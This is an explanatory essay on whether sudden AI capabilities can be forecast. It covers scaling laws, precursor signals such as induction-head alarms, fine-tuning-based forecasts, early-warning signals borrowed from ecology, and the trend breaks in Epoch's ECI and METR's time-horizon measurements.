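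If chance decides which models succeed, a forecaster can try to predict the probability of success. In the addition experiments, this worked over part of the range of model sizes. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually around that size. A forecaster who had seen that share go from 20 to 40 percent could reasonably expect it to be higher at the next size up, without knowing whether the next model would succeed.

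Estimating a small probability takes many runs, however. If 5 percent of runs succeed, a researcher needs about 45 of them for a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Researchers can train that many small models, but nobody trains 45 copies of a leading one. Below a certain size, no run succeeded. The successful group appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in the other. One-layer models failed on the longer numbers however wide they were, even though they scored perfectly on numbers of familiar length. A forecaster with only those models would have estimated the probability of success at zero and had no trend to extend.

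### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict a model's loss but not its particular abilities. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the conditions on any one day.

The examples given for this view are less convincing than the view itself. One is GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, but much of that jump comes from how the answers were scored. Another is DeepMind's Gopher models, which scored under 30 percent on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60 percent at 280 billion. That gap in size is so wide that a gradual rise would fit the scores equally well. Google's program-writing models are a more informative example because the step in size is smaller. The share of generated programs that solved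 a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

In November 2026 Yudkowsky took the same position on OpenAI's loss figures. In a remark that thezvi quoted, he said nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss. But OpenAI had released the figures only that month, so outsiders had lacked the scale they needed to make such a prediction, and the absence of forecasts is weaker evidence for his position than failed forecasts would be. Now that the figures are public, anyone who thinks the abilities are predictable can name one and the loss at which it should appear.

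### How little a sharp break shows in advance

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change direction. With one break, it is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Here y is a measure such as error or loss, and x is the quantity that grows, such as model size or the amount of data. The part before the multiplication sign is an ordinary power law plus a constant. The remaining factor adds a break at x = d, after which the curve is steeper by c on logarithmic scales. The constant f sets how gradual the break is, and the break sharpens into a corner as f approaches zero.

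The table shows how much the break has lowered the curve relative to the old power law, with c = 1 and the constant a ignored.

| x as a multiple of the break point d | Gentle break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% |

Halfway to a gentle break, the curve is a third lower than the old power law predicts, and a forecaster has a good chance of noticing. The difference is only one part in ten thousand at the same point before a sharp break. Averaging training runs reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. If repeated runs at the same size typically differ by 1 percent, it would take about 40,000 of them to make the difference twice as large as the noise. A quarter of the way to the sharp break, it would take more than 40 billion.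 Even these figures assume that the forecaster knows the old power law exactly.

Caballero and colleagues found this limit when they trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its performance curve had a break at about 415 training examples. Each point on the curve was an average of more than 1,000 runs, but the fitted curve predicted the rest accurately only when they included points up to at least 720 examples. When they generated noiseless artificial data from the formula, they still needed points up to about 415. In theory, perfect data from before the break would be enough to determine every constant, but the differences between possible curves in that range were too small for the fitting program to use.

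The formula is still useful once a break has begun. Compared with four simpler formulas, it gave the best extrapolation on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. But with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is no evidence against another break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that extrapolations from such fits are inherently uncertain. A forecaster can give a range of possible curves rather than one, but the range will be wide well before a sharp break, as it is on the flat part of an S-shaped curve.

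An engineer who had only the low-speed half of Stack's drag graphs was in much the same position. In both cases, the early part of the outcome curve does not locate the break by itself, but a different measurement might.

### Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Real jumps need not make everything unpredictable. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the frequency of use follows a power law:

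pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where pₖ is the share of predictions that need the k-th most common skill and α is a constant. Each skill that the model lacks adds to the loss in proportion to how often text requires it. Adding up everything beyond the first n skills gives

L − L∞ ∝ n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss of a model that has learned them all. This is a smooth power law made entirely of jumps. If α is 0.4, learning the 1,001st skill removes only 0.04 percent of the remaining loss, while doubling the number of skills removes 24 percent.

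Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 puzzles similar to the 16-bit one, with some puzzles coming up far more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss over all 500 fell as a smooth power law.

This is reassuring for someone who wants to predict the average, but less helpful for someone worried about one ability, because it explains why the average carries so little information about when that ability will arrive. The model also implies that rarer skills should take proportionally longer to learn, which offers another way to forecast them. If a skill needed for one token in 10,000 takes 5,000 steps to learn, a skill needed for one token in 100,000 should take about 50,000. A forecaster would have to identify the skill and count its uses in advance, and the estimate would probably still be rough because results vary between seeds.

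Real language models only partly fit the picture. Michaud and colleagues examined individual tokens in the Pythia models and found some on which the loss dropped at one particular size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several skills at once. That may be true, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary gradual learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

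Researchers still use it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text, based on the argument that repeating the text cannot teach a model rare skills that the text lacks. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which researchers measured a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average.

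The total also stays smooth only if no single skill makes up too much of it. Induction heads were an exception, since they changed so many predictions at once that the average loss curve visibly bent. A benchmark that tests one narrow ability also lacks this smoothing, because it has few other skills to average over.

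## The view that a jump can be forecast from an early sign of its cause

An ability that appears abruptly may depend on a part of the model that forms earlier. Anyone who knows which part can watch for it and estimate when the ability will follow. People who hold this view accept that some jumps are real and that earlier scores do not show where they will occur. They look for a warning elsewhere in the system, much as Jacobs used suction rather than drag to find a wing's critical Mach number.

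### One attention head as a warning of another

The most direct test of this view is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a study that one researcher ran on a single graphics card. Howe tried to predict when small transformers would learn to copy from earlier text. Induction heads do this copying, and they rely on a head in an earlier layer, which Howe calls a previous-token head.

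Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using identical settings but different random seeds. Each token depended on the one before it, and passages repeated at varying distances, so a model couldn't copy by always looking back the same number of places. A trial run had revealed that the first version of the language allowed that shortcut.

Copying counted as learned once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 at two checks in a row. A drop of 2 means that the model gives the right token about seven times the probability it otherwise would. The alarm tracked how strongly each head in the first layer attends to the previous token, and it went off when any head's score reached 0.10.

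The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came first in all 30 runs. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 percent of the steps it took to learn copying. Models with earlier alarms also tended to learn copying earlier. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

Howe tested training loss as a rival predictor and favored it by choosing the threshold that worked best on the finished data. It ranked the runs equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps too late. A rule that only detects the jump as it happens can rank the runs almost perfectly and still be useless as a forecast. Howe had planned to compare the rules on rank correlation alone and reported that this was a mistake. The small, gradual improvement in copying before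 the jump did not predict its timing, with a correlation of −0.03.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval and the other 15 to test it. Howe forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it did in all 15 test runs. This 300-step window is about a sixth as wide as the 1,750-step window that the results of earlier runs alone would have given.

Howe then froze the rule, published it and trained new models. Ten of them were wider and had less repetition in their training data, and the forecast held for all ten. Another ten learned a different artificial language, and the forecast held for nine. These blind tests are better evidence than the original 30 runs, because Howe could not adjust the rule to fit them.

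### Runs in which the ability cannot appear

An alarm that goes off in every run would never miss a jump, so Howe also measured false alarms, using runs in which copying could not appear. Ten models learned the same language without any repetition, which made copying useless. Five more had only one layer, which prevented the two heads from working together. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

This surprised Howe, who had expected the previous-token head to form in the ten two-layer models anyway. But in that language the current token is enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token helps only when passages repeat.

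Howe therefore designed a "trap" language to make the rule fail. In this language, the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction, so a previous-token head was useful even to a model that would never copy. Howe trained ten models in which copying was blocked, and all ten set off the alarm, one as early as step 650. The head was still a necessary part of the copying mechanism, but its presence no longer showed that the model would learn to copy.

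The solution was to require both the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same check. Early improvement alone had also given false alarms, in two of ten runs, but the two signs together gave none in the blocked runs of either language. In the ten trap-language models that could learn to copy, the combined rule ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

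Howe counts 33 blocked runs in all, and the combined rule gave no false alarms in them. Its true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero, since a rule with a rate of 9 percent would give none in 33 runs about one time in twenty. The measured rate also depends on which blocked runs a researcher thinks to include. For example, the simple rule would have had no false alarms if the trap language had been left out.

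### From a fixed delay to a ratio

The delay of 975 steps depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step, the gap between alarm and copying grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the batch size, the amount of text the model is trained on per step, increased the gap by a factor of 2.35. The fixed rule had passed its blind tests because neither of the changes to the settings in those tests had much effect on the overall pace of learning.

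Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to copying, with a median of 0.843. This gives the rule

time of copying ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe found the ratio after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. The forecast, fixed before that test, was that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. In five new models trained with an untried learning rate, the ratio was between 1.16 and 1.23, so all five forecasts were correct. Five is a small sample, since a rule that was right 70 percent of the time would also get all five right about one time in six.

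The new rule is also much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that copying will emerge between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a window of nearly 1,400 steps instead of 300. That is most of the range the original 30 runs covered. Unlike the old rule, it still works when the pace of learning changes, but Howe can't explain why the fraction should be about 0.84 or say whether it would be the same for another ability.

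Howe also examined seven series of public language models from three families, Pythia and two generations of OLMo. The previous-token head formed before copying in every series. In OLMo-2, the head was present after 1 billion tokens of training, when copying was still absent. This is evidence that the order of events holds outside the artificial languages, but the public models can't be used to test the timing. All five Pythia series appeared to acquire copying at about 2.1 billion tokens, partly because there are no saved checkpoints between 1.07 billion tokens and that point. The Pythia runs with different seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used have the same gap.

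Howe's study covers one ability, in models far smaller than any that people use, and the mechanism behind that ability was already known. The developer of a leading model usually has one training run and no blocked version for comparison. But blocked runs are possible at a moderate scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a project in which O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Models like these could help show whether a proposed alarm for that knowledge goes off when it shouldn't.

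### Measures worked out from a finished network

For networks that learn modular addition, Nanda and colleagues defined a progress measure, a number that changes gradually as a mechanism forms, before the visible jump. They had found that the finished network adds by rotation at five rates. To compute what they call restricted loss, they remove everything except those five rates from the network's output and measure how well what remains performs. To compute excluded loss, they remove only the five rates and measure the damage on the training examples. If the damage is growing, the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on rotation.

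In the main run, the network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From pass 1,400 to about 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss then dropped suddenly. Somebody watching the two measures would have had up to 8,000 passes of warning that the network was building a general method.

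That person would not have known how long the wait would be. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell how far a progress measure must go before the jump comes. An engineer who can calculate the suction over a wing, but not the level at which drag jumps, has the same problem. Three years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, still listed how to predict such delays from the task and the network's design as an open question.

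The five rates also came from the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could compute their measures only afterwards, from saved checkpoints. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for internal warnings is retrospective in this way. The review describes two cases in language models. In one, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. In the other, the parts that recall facts formed while performance on factual questions was flat. Both cases show that an internal change can come before a jump in performance, but not that anyone could have used it to forecast the jump, since the researchers already knew which ability they were explaining.

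Some researchers hope to avoid this problem with indicators that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One type, spectral indicators, summarises a matrix of measurements from a network by its eigenvalues, which describe how the variation is divided among independent directions. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed some in 2026, borrowing the concept of heat capacity from physics, and applied them to four kinds of transition. Howe points out that they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare their indicators with simpler ones, so nobody yet knows how well the spectral indicators would work as forecasts.

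Howe had also tested a spectral indicator, on networks that grok. In the first round of tests, it gave 34,200 steps of warning. In a second round, with the rule fixed in advance, it gave false alarms on networks that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training procedure. Hennick and Corlouer's indicator is different, so this failure is not evidence against it, but it is a good reason to test their indicator in the same way.

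Other results from Howe's 466 grokking runs show that a warning can fail when developers change their training methods. The overall size of a network's parameters predicted grokking well under ordinary training. When Howe held that size fixed, it gave no warning, although the networks still grokked. A forecaster that combined several signals had given 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms, but it also failed because the new procedure disturbed the signals that had kept its false alarms down.

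### Bringing the ability forward

A forecaster can also make weaker models show the ability early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that did no better than chance on a test and fine-tuned them, which means they trained the finished models further on examples of the test's kind of question. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, meaning at an earlier stage of pretraining or a smaller size. Fine-tuning on more examples made the success appear even earlier.

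The forecaster measures how the starting point moves as the number of examples shrinks, then extends the trend to a model with no fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues describe a model's score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is pretraining loss, B is the level of guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They found that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, roughly as

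E = k(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the two formulas to many fine-tuned models at once. In the final forecast, D is the small number of worked examples that an ordinary model sees in its prompt.

Readers of the 1918 wind tunnel results could have used the same reasoning to predict how thin airfoils would behave from how thick ones did. A heavily fine-tuned model corresponds to a thick airfoil, and an ordinary model to one too thin to show the sudden drag rise at the speeds the tunnel could reach.

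Snell and colleagues fitted their formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and the forecasts for all four tests met this standard. They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early they could have made the forecast.

| Test | How much more computation the first successful model needed than the best model used in the forecast |
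|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training computation grew fourfold every year, the best of these results would amount to about a year's warning, and the worst to less than six months. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's programming score from models with a thousandth of its computation, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems. Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from models that showed no sign of the ability, which is much harder. One of their forecasts for GSM8K failed, although others made from both more and less computation succeeded.

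Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Loss differs by only about 0.15 between 70 and 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1, which would have counted as a success in the earlier tests, is large for models of this size.

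This method requires a test of the ability and examples to train on, but no knowledge of the model's inner workings. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. They expect that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and they haven't tested it on models with very different designs or training methods. To forecast a dangerous ability, the forecaster would have to teach that ability to weaker models.

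### Warnings that need no known mechanism

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings that would apply to many systems. Their best-known idea is critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes it for systems that can tip suddenly from one stable state to another. For example, a lightly harvested fish stock soon returns to its usual size after a bad year. As harvesting approaches the level at which the stock would collapse, the pull back to that size weakens and recovery takes longer, until at the tipping point the stock does not recover at all.

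Nobody has to disturb the system on purpose to see this, because weather and other accidents do it all the time. Let y be the distance from the usual state, and suppose a random shock of typical size σ arrives at regular intervals:

next y = a × y + shock

The number a is the share of a disturbance that is left when the next shock arrives. It is near 0 when recovery is fast and near 1 when recovery is slow. The variance of y, a measure of how widely it swings, is

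σ² / (1 − a²)

The variance is 1.3 times σ² when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9, and 50 times when a is 0.99. As a rises, each value also gets closer to the one before it, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. An observer who sees both variance and autocorrelation increase can suspect that a tipping point is near without knowing its cause. In a simulated fish stock, Scheffer and colleagues raised the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, just short of collapse. The correlation between successive values rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the typical swing became more than five times as large.

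Experiments have confirmed the effect in living systems. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years and used a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) also cites laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly from disturbances as they approached collapse. These researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point of the right kind and could compare their results with controls.

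Without those advantages, the signs are much less reliable. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated how often rising variance would signal a real collapse and how often it would give a false alarm. They used a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. For each, they simulated hundreds of versions heading for a tipping point and hundreds of stable ones.

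| Data | Number of observations | Collapses caught if 5% of stable cases give false alarms | False alarms if the rule has to catch 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

A rule that ignored the data and raised the alarm at random in 5 percent of cases would catch 5 percent of collapses. Rising variance did no better than that on the water flea data and hardly any better on the ice core data. Boettiger and Hastings used a method that fits an explicit model of an approaching tipping point. It made no errors on the ice core data and caught 34 percent of the water flea collapses at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

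False alarms matter even more when collapses are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 systems are approaching a tipping point, and a rule flags 90 percent of them but also 49 percent of the others. It gives 45 correct alarms and about 466 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that in financial markets, rising variability came before every known crash in its data, but seven other strong rises led to no crash. Even the correct signals did not show when the crash would come.

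### Cases chosen after the event

Much of the evidence for early warnings comes from historical collapses, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how relying on them can mislead. They simulated populations in constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 of the populations still collapsed by chance. When they examined only those 266, they found rising variance and autocorrelation in many of them.

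A population collapses by chance only after an unlucky run of losses in quick succession. The run makes the population's size swing more widely and successive counts more alike. A researcher looking back from the collapse will see these changes as a warning, but most populations that begin such a run recover, so a forecaster watching at the time would have been right to expect a recovery. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large swing can create the same false impression, whether or not a collapse follows.

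The same danger arises when AI researchers search the earlier checkpoints of a model that has acquired an ability for something that changed beforehand. A model has so many measurable quantities that some will have changed at a suitable time by chance. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with replicates, in which researchers keep every case instead of only the collapses. Howe's 30 runs and blocked models were an experiment of this kind.

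### Transitions without a signal

Some systems change suddenly without first showing signs of slowing down. A large outside shock or an unlikely run of chance events can push a healthy system into another state. Conditions may also change so fast that the system passes its tipping point before anyone can measure a trend. Boettiger and colleagues note that in some models whose populations vary chaotically, a small change in conditions can cause an extinction with no rise in variance beforehand. In one of these models, the variance falls as extinction approaches, so an observer watching for a rise would be falsely reassured.

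Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual warning signals can be missing even in fairly simple ecological models with a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show these signals but never tip.

Several jumps in AI resemble the silent cases. Chance plays a large part when the random seed determines whether a model acquires an ability, as in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. A developer who trains a model with ten times the computation of the last one may pass a threshold in a single step, with no models in between to show a trend. A chart of released models often has fewer points than the ice-core record, and the models differ in much more than size. Generic signals are more likely to work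 within a single training run, which provides thousands of measurements. But the standard theory of critical slowing down assumes a settled state that the system returns to, and a network that is still learning has none.

### Knowing the sign before the first case

Howe knew to watch for previous-token heads because Olsson and colleagues had already analyzed models that could copy. Nanda and colleagues found their five rates in a network that had already learned to add. Boerlijst and colleagues complain that in ecology, too, the detailed knowledge needed to predict a collapse often becomes available only afterward. Researchers trying to forecast a new ability in the most advanced model may have no earlier example to study.

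Aerodynamicists did not forecast the first drag rise from an early sign of its cause, but their method worked for later wings. AI developers keep training new models, so a precursor found in one model could likewise give warning in the next, provided that both acquire the ability in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in training runs with different seeds, which gives some grounds for hope. But it also reports that the part of a model that carries out a method can change during training, so a warning sign based on one attention head might miss the same ability when another part produces it.

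The best chance of a warning before the first case is to produce the ability deliberately in a small model, study how it forms there, and watch for the same mechanism in larger models. Snell and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning can bring some abilities forward, and Howe has shown how to test an alarm once the mechanism is known. Combining the two methods would work only if the mechanism in the fine-tuned small model is the same one that later forms in the large model without fine-tuning. There is no good evidence for this yet, because Snell and colleagues leave open what fine-tuning changes inside a model.

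## Have forecasts of AI progress survived changes of trend?

Most people who forecast AI progress have no precursor to watch. They plot scores against release dates, fit a line and extend it. Several of the best-known trends changed slope between 2024 and 2026, so anyone can now check how earlier forecasts turned out.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI made a systematic check in April 2026 using four measures of ability. Two already existed: its own index, the ECI, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics tests, and the fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

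The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from slowest to fastest implied growth. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A line for each group | A possible jump and a new pace when reasoning models arrive |
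| Line with at most one break | Slope may change once | A new pace from a date that the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual speed-up |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | A speed-up whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A pace that keeps doubling |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

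For the time horizon, y was a logarithm, so a straight line already meant that the horizon doubled at regular intervals.

The researchers scored the curves by imitating a forecaster working at successive dates. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. Then they added one more model and repeated the process. Their main criterion was the typical error over the following six months. They also left out parts of the data to see whether a different curve would score best.

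On three of the measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Some other steepening curves predicted nearly as well on particular measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. It also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. They therefore give little reason to think every ability sped up.

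The winning curve would not have helped forecasters before the change, because it needs scores from at least two reasoning models to fit its second line. The researchers also chose their eight candidates in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had arrived. The study is therefore better evidence about how to forecast after a new trend has begun than before.

GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023, and the best models without reasoning have gained about 6 points a year. At that pace, the leading score in November 2025 would have been about 142. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, with a range of about 152 to 158 in Epoch AI's table. The old trend was therefore too low by 12 points, or two years of progress at its rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the leading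 model could handle tasks about five times as long as the forecast implied.

### When the pace changed

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon by 40 percent in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so that model can hardly have caused the April change.

The fitted breakpoint may come before the release of reasoning models because the two fitted lines are made to meet. Suppose scores rise by 6 points a year, jump by 4 points when reasoning models arrive, and then rise by 14 points a year. The fitted lines would cross half a year before the models arrive, because the steeper line gains 8 points a year on the other and needs half a year to gain those 4 points. Another possible explanation is that developers were already using more reinforcement learning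 before anyone released a reasoning model.

The choice of breakpoint matters even more when the new trend is short. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives two fits to the company's scores. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it comes at the next version, Opus 4.6. Over six months, these fits forecast gains of 14 and 34 points. Moving the break more than doubles the new slope because very few models determine it, but barely changes the old slope, which is based on many.

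### The seven-month doubling

METR measures time horizons by paying skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and recording how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long a person takes on tasks where the model had an even chance of success, not how long the model worked.

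METR's original report, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. It also noted that progress since 2024 might be faster, with horizons doubling every three to five months, but it based this on only six models. The report therefore contained two possible forecasts, one based on many years of data and the other on the latest few points.

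The seven-month line was quite accurate at first. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared the line with four later models, from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that each reached its horizon one to three months earlier than predicted. With a seven-month doubling time, this means their horizons were about 10 to 35 percent longer than expected.

Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes. On the seven-month line, that difference amounts to about another six months of progress, which would put Opus 4.5 seven to nine months ahead of schedule. METR then revised its task set, and the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, showed a doubling about every four months across 2024 and 2025, and every three months in 2025 alone. The forecast based on six recent models had been closer than the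 one based on the long record.

The horizon grows 64-fold in two years if it doubles every four months, compared with about 11-fold at the old pace of doubling every seven months. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, however. Epoch AI estimates it at 40 percent, which would mean doubling every five months and growing about 28-fold in two years.

#### Uncertain horizons and a steadier trend

A single model's horizon is a rough estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons in late 2025. Solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably, so a lucky run or some well-chosen training data could look like a change of trend. Opus 4.5 alone would therefore be weak evidence for a faster trend.

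The slope of METR's trend is more robust to errors in the human task times than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for these errors, where METR had treated the times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same.

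An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR timed stronger programmers on harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and it would understate the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in how much progress they represent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly increases with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model family improves at a steady pace, its horizon will grow quickly between about 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly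 after that.

This could produce a false trend break in 2023 or 2024, but it does not explain the speed-up that continued in 2025. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by about the end of 2024, and each doubling after that should have been harder to gain. If Fithian is right, ability improved more than the later doublings suggest.

#### What forecasters expected next

In early 2026, some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. Developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small share of their computation, and they could not keep multiplying it once it took up a large share. On this view, progress would return in 2026 or 2027 to the seven-month line or to a higher line parallel to it.

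The time horizon is becoming a less precise measure just as the two forecasts move far enough apart to test. Starting from Opus 4.5, doubling every four months would give a horizon of about 39 hours after a year, while the old pace would give about 16. Telling the two apart requires many tasks that take a skilled person several days, and people to do them all. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

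### One speed-up at each company

A chart of the best score so far combines many companies' models into one curve. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that its writer has kept adding to, separates the companies. In the ECI data, OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's pace showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025.

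OpenAI's faster models led the field for a while after 2024, so its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic took the lead after its own speed-up. The industry's curve appears to have two breaks, but each company sped up only once, and the current pace is not four times the original. A forecaster who saw two doublings and expected a third would be extending a pattern that no company had followed.

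nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, forecasters had a chance to anticipate the second one. They knew what the new training had done for OpenAI and could have expected a similar gain wherever another company adopted it. They would still have needed to know when Anthropic would do so.

METR has a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, METR concluded that progress at the company became about twice as fast, and guessed that this was mostly because AI was helping with research. Growth in training computation had not sped up. METR also thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it had to redact the details, so outsiders can't judge how much the new training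 might explain.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was adopting a method that OpenAI already had, its new pace should hold steady or fade. If AI assistance is responsible, the pace should keep increasing as the assistants improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time. The ECI had shown no second speed-up at OpenAI by early December 2026. This counts somewhat in favour of nostalgebraist's explanation, though OpenAI's agents may have had less time to make a difference.

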